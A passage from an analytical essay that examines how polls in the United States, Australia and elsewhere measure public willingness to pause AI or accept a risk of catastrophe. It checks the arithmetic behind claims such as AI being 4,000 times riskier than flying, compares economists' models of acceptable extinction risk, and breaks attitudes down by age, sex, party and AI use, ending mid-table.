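American pollsters have put the rivalry with China into the question in several ways. For a December 2025 Fox News poll, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly interviewed 1,001 registered voters selected at random from a national voter file. About eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Only the second option mentioned China, however, so a voter who thought the United States could be careful and still stay ahead had no reason to see a drawback to caution.

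In April 2026, Change Research, an American polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz, the company's head of product, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority did. Even with this risk stated, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the company had asked 2,299 voters a similar question, in which the drawback was that American companies would become less competitive globally, and a majority again favored stricter rules. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's development of AI, so their support for stricter rules did not come from indifference to the race.

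Losing the lead in AI is a bigger sacrifice for people who care more about having it. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. For that 22%, accepting a condition like "even if we fall behind China" means giving up very little. Many Americans also said they were unsure whether the United States or China was more advanced.

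Other pollsters asked about caution that would delay AI. The Axios Harris poll of 2025 asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone has proved it safe, which could take a year or a century.

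Some of the best-known results come from questions that don't state any downside to caution. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked only whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026, immediately after the Politico poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that the general preference was to slow it down.

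| Poll | Choice or statement | Price of caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 (US) | Pause, since AI is good enough now, or continue for significant benefits | Lost benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Politico, September 2026 (Canada, UK) | Fall behind for the sake of safety, or stay ahead despite risks | National position | 53% accept falling behind |
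| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead passes to China | Lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | Lead over rivals, only implied | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if slower, or move fast and risk mistakes | Slower progress | 77% get it right, 23% move fast |
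| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Delay of unknown length | 64% in favour |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Slow down or stop | None stated | Slowing preferred, very few for stopping |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | None | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| YouGov, July 2023 | Slow down or speed up | None | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |

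Shares from different rows are hard to compare because some pollsters counted undecided people and others did not. Excluding "don't know" answers, 61% of Americans in the Politico poll chose a pause and 39% chose continuing. That 61% is still well below the 77% and 80% who chose caution in the Axios Harris and Fox polls. The alternatives to caution probably explain part of the gap, since few people like the idea of companies rushing and making mistakes, while "significant benefits" are harder to turn down. A pause is also a more drastic step than being careful.

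The Future of Life Institute's survey found a similar spread within a single sample. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Asked about AI as capable as human experts, 57% rejected developing it under current conditions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that majorities considered the benefits of such systems a good reason to develop them and the risks a good reason not to.

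Most Americans in the CBS poll said the country must develop AI faster than China, but respondents also generally preferred slowing down. The poll did not make them choose between the two. Both wishes can be met only if China also slows down or if the American lead is large enough to shrink safely. People who hold both may believe one of these conditions is true, or they may never have had reason to compare the two wishes.

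The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them very important without having to choose between them. Still, the ranking suggests which aims most people would keep if they had to give some up, and it matches what voters chose in the Change Research survey.

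### What a vote for a pause establishes

Respondents who choose a pause give up nothing, since their answer doesn't take away their chatbots or delay their medical treatment. Politico's pause option also reassured them that AI is good enough as it is. They are unlikely to picture the people who would lose the most from a pause, such as patients whose disease a later system might have helped to cure. As the press reported them, neither option specified how long the pause would last or whether other countries would join it.

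The phrase "significant benefits" is just as open to interpretation, and many Americans seem to expect rather little from AI. In the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, only 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security, six in ten Americans thought AI would improve scientific research, but only 43% thought it would help the economy and 37% national security, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). People who doubt that AI will do much for the economy or for security would see little loss in pausing it.

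The logic can be written in the same terms as the earlier calculation for balance questions. Let C be the benefits that a respondent expects to lose through a pause, L the badness of a catastrophe, and r the amount by which she thinks a pause would lower its probability. She supports the pause if

r × L > C

If L is again 1,000, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points is worth 20. Someone who thinks a pause would do that, and expects to lose benefits worth 10, supports it. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the chance by only 0.1 points, which is worth 1, and expects to lose benefits worth 0.5 also supports it. A poll counts these as the same answer, although the first person would accept a serious loss to avoid a serious danger, while the second thinks the danger is slight and the future benefits even slighter.

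By the same inequality, a vote to continue is weak evidence that someone accepts the risk. A respondent might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% but believe that a pause in his country would only move the research abroad. His r is then zero, so he would choose to continue, even though he may fear catastrophe more than anyone who voted for the pause. Some of the Americans who saw more than a very small risk and still wanted to continue may have reasoned this way.

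Campaigners for a pause often treat the question as simpler than that. After an Anthropic employee put the probability of AI destroying humanity above 10%, Didier Coeurnelle, who coordinates the campaign group PauseAI in Belgium, said that people would not board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding in mid-air. Most people would agree about the plane. But unlike a traveller who stays at home, a country that pauses alone does not know even roughly what it would miss, and it would still be exposed to the risks of AI developed elsewhere.

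Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, objects to the Politico results for another reason. He calls them a classic technology panic, with few bad effects today and much fear about the future. He points out that in every country except Spain a third or more of respondents rarely or never used AI, and he expects their views to improve as they experience its benefits. Pew's German results give this some support, since people who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than those who had heard little. In the United States, however, both use and worry have risen so far. In December 2025, 48% of the voters in the Fox poll used AI at least monthly, up 6 points in half a year, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. Worry might have grown faster without the wider use.

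The vagueness of any one question matters less when many questions produce similar results. Pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution against lost benefits, slower progress, weaker companies and risks to the country's lead over China, and each time more people have chosen caution. A bipartisan pair of pollsters, a commercial polling company, a news organisation and a campaign group have all found this, so it is hard to attribute to one sponsor or to one phrase such as "good enough". For example, Politico's reassuring wording cannot explain the answers to Change Research's question, which had no such phrase and stated the downside of caution plainly.

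These questions describe different kinds of loss from caution, but never specify how large the loss would be. "Slower" and "potentially" could describe a trivial loss or an enormous one, and people can agree to both words while thinking of the trivial one. A pollster could test how much loss people would accept by telling randomly chosen groups that a pause would last one year, five years or twenty, or that it would delay a particular medical treatment by a stated time. The French answers suggest that support would fall at some point, since changing the kind of loss removed almost all of the cautious side's lead.

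Support for caution also drops sharply when it means never building the technology. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 17% thought that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, compared with 40% who wanted to halt it until it was proven safe and controllable. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of Americans, 49.5% disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. Only 35.6% agreed that, given those benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, but fewer disagreed. Most supporters of a pause therefore seem to want a delay until AI is proven safe, though how much proof they would want remains unclear.

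## How much risk people say they would accept

Unlike most pollsters, researchers at the University of Queensland put percentages and years into their questions. Their Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) 2025 covered 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority supported a delay of 50 years. Asked about safety standards, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

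Noetel's article gives these results as rounded percentages, without the wording of the questions or a definition of "catastrophic". The half who did not refuse the 1% risk may therefore include people who were unsure. With 933 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the people who refused could represent a small majority or a small minority of Australians.

The question about delay has an advantage over the polls on pausing, because everyone compares the same two risks, whatever they think the real danger is. The answers are also reasonably consistent. Someone who thinks the benefits on offer are not worth a 1% risk should be willing to give them up, even permanently, to remove a 4.5% risk. That could explain why so many people accepted a 50-year delay. Since 80% supported the ten-year delay and about half did not refuse the 1% risk, at least about 30% of the sample did both.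 Unless they were simply unsure about the 1% risk, these people would accept some danger from AI but would still wait ten years to reduce it.

The first round of SARA, in January and February 2024, was more conventional. It surveyed 1,141 Australian adults from an opt-in panel. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each type of person would respond, then weighted each type by its share of the population in the census. Four in ten supported developing AI and three in ten opposed it. When respondents picked the government's top priorities for AI, preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first. But they could pick a priority without considering what they would give up for it, and the 2025 round improved on this by stating what they would gain or lose. The 2024 round was funded by the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, part of a movement that gives great weight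 to reducing the risk of extinction, which is a reason to check the exact wording of the questions before relying heavily on the answers.

No survey in another country appears to have asked people whether they would accept a stated percentage risk of catastrophe in return for stated benefits. Pollsters elsewhere do ask for percentages, but for how likely people think a catastrophe is. For example, in a British poll listed by the campaign group PauseAI, the public put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%. The most direct evidence of how much risk people would accept therefore comes from one sample in one country, where people are fairly gloomy about AI by international standards.

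### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than people want?

Noetel compares the aviation-level safety that 94% expected with forecasts of AI disaster. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. He writes that expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. He concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The University of Queensland also gives the 4,000 figure and says it rises to 30,000 using AI experts' estimates.

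The image of five aircraft comes from multiplying aviation's 150 deaths a year by 4,000. That makes 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which would fill five aircraft with some 330 people each. Noetel does not show how he arrived at 4,000, but one simple calculation gives the same number. A 2% risk spread over the 75 years to 2100 is 1 in 3,750 a year, which is 4,000 times the yearly risk of 1 in 15 million for someone who flies twice a year. By the same calculation, 30,000 corresponds to a 15% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which is within the range of averages (14% to 19.4%) that PauseAI lists for a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

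This calculation works only if the catastrophe kills everyone, because it treats a 2% chance of catastrophe as a 2% chance of death for each person. The forecasts probably refer to a smaller catastrophe, since the figures of 2% and 12% match those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows what a 2% risk by 2100 amounts to under different definitions, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion.

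| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | Multiple of the risk of flying twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity (820 million) | 219,000 | 1,460 | 400 |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 | 1,100 |
| Everyone (8.2 billion) | 2.2 million | 14,600 | 4,000 |

The 4,000 multiple and the five Dreamliners a day therefore rest on different assumptions. For someone who flies twice a year, AI is 4,000 times as dangerous as flying if the catastrophe is extinction, but the expected deaths would then fill about 18 aircraft a day. They would fill five only if the catastrophe killed 2.25 billion people, a number no common definition uses. Under the tournament's definition, they would fill closer to two. The table's last two columns differ because the average person takes only about one flight every two years. Even the smallest multiple in the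 table is 400, so Noetel is right that forecasters put the danger from AI far above that of flying.

The definition of catastrophe matters even more in another survey. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech asked 272 AI experts to assess risks in 24 categories, and the experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years at 10% or more (University of Queensland, 2026). That is about 2% a year, or 75 times the yearly rate implied by a 2% risk by 2100. Many of the experts likely had smaller disasters in mind, since they also rated AI a severe threat to the financial and information technology sectors, but they may just be more worried than the forecasters.

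Risk per flight and risk per century can be put in the same units, but the result depends on several choices, including how many flights to count. If each use of an AI system counted as a flight, and people used such systems a billion times a day, aviation's standard of 1 in 30 million would allow 33 deaths a day, or about 12,000 a year. Air crashes also happen separately, and investigators learn from each one. An AI catastrophe would kill its victims together, and if nobody survived, no one could correct the design. Airlines' safety records come from billions of journeys a year, while the AI figure comes from forecasters' judgement about something that has never happened.

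It is doubtful whether the 94% meant anything like this. People who "expect" AI to be as safe as flying may be predicting that it will be or demanding that it should be. They may also have been thinking of chatbots or driverless cars, which are easier to compare with flying. If they did mean catastrophe, the standard is very strict. Two flights a year until 2100 add up to a risk of 1 in 200,000, or 0.0005%. Yet about half of the same respondents did not refuse a 1% risk, which is 2,000 times as high. At least 44% of the sample must have given both answers.

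The most likely reason is that the aviation question didn't ask people to give anything up. Most people would choose airline-level safety for anything, or a pause, if they had to give up nothing for it. Noetel argues that even the lowest expert estimate far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The aviation answers support that, but the trade-off answers are more divided. About half of Australians would not tolerate a 1% risk for the benefits described, and the answers don't show how many of the rest would tolerate 2%.

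### Why small probabilities are hard to answer

A respondent who turns down a 1% risk might accept 0.1%. This is hard to learn from polls, because people's answers change much less with the size of a quantity than its importance would suggest. Economists and psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues, in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 birds.

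James Hammitt and John Graham, in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999), reviewed surveys that asked people how much they would pay to reduce a health risk. For small risks, a reduction twice as large should be worth about twice as much. In most of the surveys, the amount people said they would pay rose by far less, and sometimes hardly at all.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), offered a formula for how people weigh probabilities when choosing between gambles. For losses, the typical participant behaved as if a probability p had the weight

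w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

By this formula a 1% risk has a weight of about 4% and a 0.1% risk about 0.8%, so a risk ten times as large counts for less than five times as much. The 5% and 0.5% in SARA's question about delay become about 11% and 2.5%, so a delay that cuts the risk by 4.5 percentage points seems to cut it by 8.6. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the formula from students' choices between sums of money, so it is only a rough guide to how Australians feel about catastrophe. But if it holds even approximately, many of the people who refused a 1% risk would also refuse a 0.1% risk.

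Visual aids can help respondents distinguish between small risks. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) showed some respondents the size of a risk as a field of dots. The amounts those respondents said they would pay were roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk, which was not true of respondents without a visual aid. A survey on AI could do the same, for example by showing 1,000 dots with ten coloured red for a 1% risk and one for a 0.1% risk.

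Some people would give the same answer whatever the size of the risk, because they reject the idea of a trade. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people refuse to exchange for anything else, especially money. One example is the belief that nobody should destroy natural forests and so drive species to extinction. Participants who held such a value tended to say that the act was equally wrong however much damage it did. Someone with a protected value against gambling with humanity would object equally to a 1% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk.

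Refusing even to consider a trade can also be a way to show good character. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues told participants about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought less of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose the boy. When the choice was between two children's lives, they admired an administrator who thought it over. SARA's offer is closer to the second choice, since it sets a risk to life against longer lives. More people would probably refuse an offer of higher incomes alone.

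In later experiments, Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who claimed to have protected values often made exceptions when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Some of the Australians who refused a 1% risk might therefore accept a smaller one if asked. The simplest test would be to offer randomly chosen groups the same benefits at risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If refusals rose steadily with the risk, most people would be weighing the risk against the benefits. If about half refused at every level, they would be rejecting the trade on principle or ignoring the number.

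### What economists calculate

Economists have also calculated how much risk of extinction a given gain could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) starts from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. Americans' choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 the average person consumes in a year. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Using AI is worth the risk in this model as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

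With a 1% yearly risk, that ratio is 10. A year of life is worth only six years of consumption at the start, so society should run the AI. As people grow richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. When that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should continue for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. With a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is 5, which is below the starting value of six, so society should not run the AI at all.

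Jones's second model is closer to SARA's question, because the risk comes all at once. AI is worth having if

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

where δ is the chance that AI kills everyone and U is the total wellbeing people can expect. With a risk aversion of 2 and Jones's other assumptions, which include discounting the future by 1% a year, U for a mortality rate m and a growth rate g works out as

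U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Without AI, growth is 2% and mortality is 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. U is then 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, U is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Very fast growth adds little because, at this level of risk aversion, wellbeing has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

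SARA's offer can go into the same formula. Twenty extra years raise life expectancy from 100 to 120, so m falls to 0.83%. With growth still at 2% and the climate ignored, U is 381.8 − 26.1 = 355.7, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/355.7, or 8.6%. The result stays between 8% and 10% for risk aversion values from 1 to 3, because longer life does not lose its value the way extra money does. Jones makes the same point about his own case in which AI halves mortality, where the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter even for cautious people.

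Growiec and Prettner (2026) find much lower limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept if AI takes over decision-making and either kills everyone at once or makes the economy grow very fast. In their example, the economy grows by 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The table compares their results with Jones's.

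| Study and gain from AI | Risk aversion 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth | 35% | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones: 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% | – | 29% | 26.5% |
| Jones: infinite consumption at once | 93% | – | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | – |

(Growiec and Prettner's text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but their table shows it as a probability of 0.0028.)

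At a risk aversion of 2, Jones would allow a risk thousands of times as large as Growiec and Prettner would, for less growth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a minimum below which life is no better than death, and much of the difference comes from how far above it they place people today. Their figures can be reproduced by putting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum, which leaves people so close to the ceiling of wellbeing that no amount of growth can do much for them. By Jones's measure, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 47,000 at 2, although what Americans pay to avoid danger suggests six years. If today's consumption were 47 times the minimum instead, the same formulas would allow a risk of about 9% at 1.5 and 1.2% at 2.

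Growiec and Prettner's limits are therefore probably too strict for a population that behaves as Americans do. Their broader argument, which is relevant to SARA, depends less on this assumption. They point out that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than a risk to humanity, because families and societies can recover from individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction. Jones also says his model leaves out this difference, since it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people see the two differently, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

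In Jones's model, a risk of up to 8.6% is acceptable in exchange for 20 more years of life, but half of the Australians in SARA refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. If they believed the offer and took "catastrophe" to mean extinction, their refusal makes sense as long as they think extinction is at least nine times as bad as the individual deaths involved. Anyone who cares about future generations could easily think so. Distrust would also make refusal reasonable. Only 23% of SARA's respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe, and a person who suspects that a promised 1% is really 10% should refuse even by Jones's formula.

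### The case for taking larger risks

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today should accept much higher risks than these. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it with dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive is going to die without it. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

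(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

If AI added only 20 years, as in SARA's question, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and any risk below 33% would meet it. At SARA's 1%, a person with 40 years left could expect 59.4 years by accepting and 40 by refusing. The 33% limit is almost four times the one from Jones's model, mainly because 20 extra years are a much bigger gain for someone with 40 years left than for someone with 100, as Jones assumes. Bostrom's simplest model also doesn't discount later years, which raises the limit further. He grants that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and he also examines models in which people discount later years or each extra year matters less than the one before. These changes lengthen the delay he considers best,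 but it is still usually months or a few years, unless the danger is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves the value of future generations for later work. This is the main reason his answer is so far from the Australians'. A parent who refuses a 1% risk may be thinking about grandchildren who have not been born, but Bostrom's calculation excludes them, along with any wish for humanity to continue after one's own death. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he wrote his reply, would stand to gain from radical life extension, but he calls Bostrom's push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He sees the race towards superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

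Bostrom's figures also help to judge the ten-year delay that 80% of Australians supported. He puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would have given each of these people 20 more years, every year of delay loses 1.24 billion years of life. If the catastrophe is extinction, cutting its probability from 5% to 0.5% saves 4.5% of 8.2 billion people on average, or 369 million. Each of them would otherwise lose 60 years (the 40 they have left and the 20 that AI would add), for a total of about 22 billion years of life. The delay therefore saves more years of life than it loses if it is shorter than 22 / 1.24, or about 18 years.

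By that calculation, the 80% made a good choice, even if only people alive today count. It would have been a bad choice if AI could extend life to 1,400 years, because the limit would then fall to about six years. The limit falls below two years if AI adds 20 years of life but the catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity.

None of these versions can justify waiting 50 years for the same reduction in risk, yet a majority of SARA's respondents supported that delay. They may have been counting future generations, for whom the lower risk would outweigh a 50-year delay, or they may doubt that AI will extend anyone's life. They may also have reacted to 50 years much as they did to ten, just as Desvousges's respondents said they would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

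## Who is more willing to accept risk within a country

Surveys that break down results by age, sex or party have mostly asked how concerned people are, what AI will do to jobs, or whether it does more harm than good. Few have asked what risk people would accept. The breakdowns are still a rough guide, because people who expect more harm from AI will usually be less willing to accept it for the same benefits. Only a few studies have also measured how readily people take risks.

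### Age

Older people used to be warier of AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, older Americans were less supportive of developing it (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*). In 2026 the Pew Research Center still found that, in 15 of its 37 countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be mainly concerned about AI.

Young adults are often more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. One of the widest gaps is in the Philippines, where 36% of adults under 35 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 11% of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). Young adults are also more pessimistic in Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, India, Indonesia and Malaysia. Part of the gap exists because older people are more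 likely to be unsure, but they are no more likely to think AI will create jobs.

In some countries, young people's general concern about AI is catching up with that of older people. Since 2024 the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who are mainly concerned has risen from 40% to 55%, while it has held steady or fallen among older Americans. In Sweden it rose in one year from 24% to 45% among adults under 35, and from 36% to 43% among those aged 50 and over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The figure for all adults was 39%. However, young Americans were less likely than those aged 45 to 59 to expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs (three-quarters compared with 84%).

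Fear for their own jobs does not seem to explain young Americans' pessimism about AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a probability sample of about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. In the first round, 29% of those aged 18 to 29 worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. The youngest group was more negative about much else. In the second round, 67% of them expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over, and 51% expected it to harm education and skills, compared with 29% of the older group.

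### Awareness, income and education

Age is hard to separate from awareness of AI, because young adults were more likely than people aged 50 and over to have heard a lot about it in all 36 countries where Pew could compare age groups. In Spain, 67% of young adults had, compared with 16% of the older group.

In many countries, including Germany, people who have heard a lot about AI are more positive about it than others are. But in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, they were also more likely to expect job losses, partly because fewer of them were unsure.

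People with lower incomes and less education are also more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. But in many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes and more education are more likely to expect job losses, and in about a third of all the countries they are more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. They may be less concerned because they expect other people to bear most of the harm, and because they get more out of AI themselves. In the United States, the share of people using AI tools rises with each level of education, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

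### Sex and the appetite for risk

In 11 of the countries Pew surveyed, women are more likely than men to expect AI to reduce jobs. Most of the 11 are rich countries. In France, the difference is 10 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that American women are also more negative than men about AI's future.

Beatrice Magistro, who studies AI governance at Northeastern University, and her colleagues tried to find out why men and women differ in their views of AI's risks. They surveyed almost 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023 and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026, according to Caltech, where one of them works. Asked on a scale of one to ten whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87, NDTV reports. The gap is modest, and both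 averages are below the midpoint of 5.5, so women also leaned slightly towards the benefits.

The researchers used lottery-style questions to measure how far each person avoids risk. Women who were less averse to risk were about as sceptical of AI as men. The researchers also varied how certain it was that AI would create jobs, and the gap between men and women disappeared when the gains were guaranteed, according to Euronews (2026). Magistro concluded that the gap "seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The test slightly favours that conclusion, since almost anyone would welcome guaranteed new jobs, which leaves little room for a gap. The researchers also found that women's work is more exposed to AI, which would give them a reason for caution unrelated to temperament.

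*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a daily American survey with a much larger sample. Since April 2024, Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University and not the Stanford economist, has paid 11 new people a day to rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Respondents also rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

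Among the 8,551 people who had answered by the end of May 2026, support for AI was 0.203 points higher for each extra point of willingness to take risks. Someone at 8 on the risk scale would be about 1.2 points more supportive than someone at 2, slightly more than the gap between "somewhat agree" and "agree". People with no willingness to take risks were close to neutral about AI. Support differed less by trust in other people, averaging 1.11 among those who thought most people can be trusted and 0.89 among those who thought you can't be too careful.

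The slope fits the idea that people give the same risk different weights, represented by b in Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula. But Jones did not ask how dangerous respondents think AI is, so people who like taking risks may think the danger is smaller rather than mind the same danger less. Jones also recruited through Prolific, an opt-in panel.

Men's support in this survey averaged 1.34 and women's 0.67. Support was 0.203 higher for each additional point of risk appetite on the 0–10 scale, so risk appetite alone would explain the gap only if men scored 0.67 / 0.203 = 3.3 points higher than women. A difference that large is implausible, so risk aversion probably explains only part of women's lower support.

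### Party

Conservative Americans used to be more cautious about AI than liberals. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. For AI in general, the link was too weak to be reliable. In Jones's data, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may like a powerful technology more when their own party is in government, in which case the pattern could reverse again.

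The September 2026 Politico poll included a question about a pause in AI development. The Blaze breaks down the American results by 2024 presidential vote.

| Answer | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development | 44% | 58% |
| Continue | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 16% | 13% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk of this | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk of this | 27% | 29% |

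Trump voters favored a pause by 4 points, but that lead is too small to be sure of. If they made up about a third of the 2,064 respondents, the margin of error on the lead is about 7 points. Harris voters favored a pause by 30 points. Both groups were less undecided than the whole sample, where 22% did not know, so many people who voted for neither candidate must have had no opinion.

Trump voters were less likely than Harris voters to support a pause, but they also saw less risk. About 61% of them thought the risk of destruction was moderate or worse, compared with 72% of Harris voters. This 11-point gap is nearly as large as the 14-point gap in support for a pause. At least 17% of Trump voters and at least 14% of Harris voters saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause. Because these minimums are so close, the poll gives little evidence that the two groups would respond differently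 to the same danger.

The parties differ more over regulation than over AI's likely impact. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

There is less evidence on politics in other countries. In eight of the 28 countries where Pew measured ideology, people on the left were more likely than people on the right to expect AI to increase inequality. The 31-point gap in the United States was one of the widest. As Pew points out, people on the left worry more about inequality in general, so this is weak evidence of how they view AI's other dangers.

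### Use

In almost every country Gallup polled in 2026, the people who used AI most were the least anxious about it. In the United States, however, less frequent users were more likely to be worried (80%) than people who had never used it (74%), while daily users were the least likely (68%), according to Cave. Even among daily users, half or fewer trusted the information AI gives them in Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, the UK and the United States, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports.

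Annenberg's figures show which opinions differ between users and non-users. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it between once and a few times. The figures on medical research come from the spring round, and the rest come from the summer round.

| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
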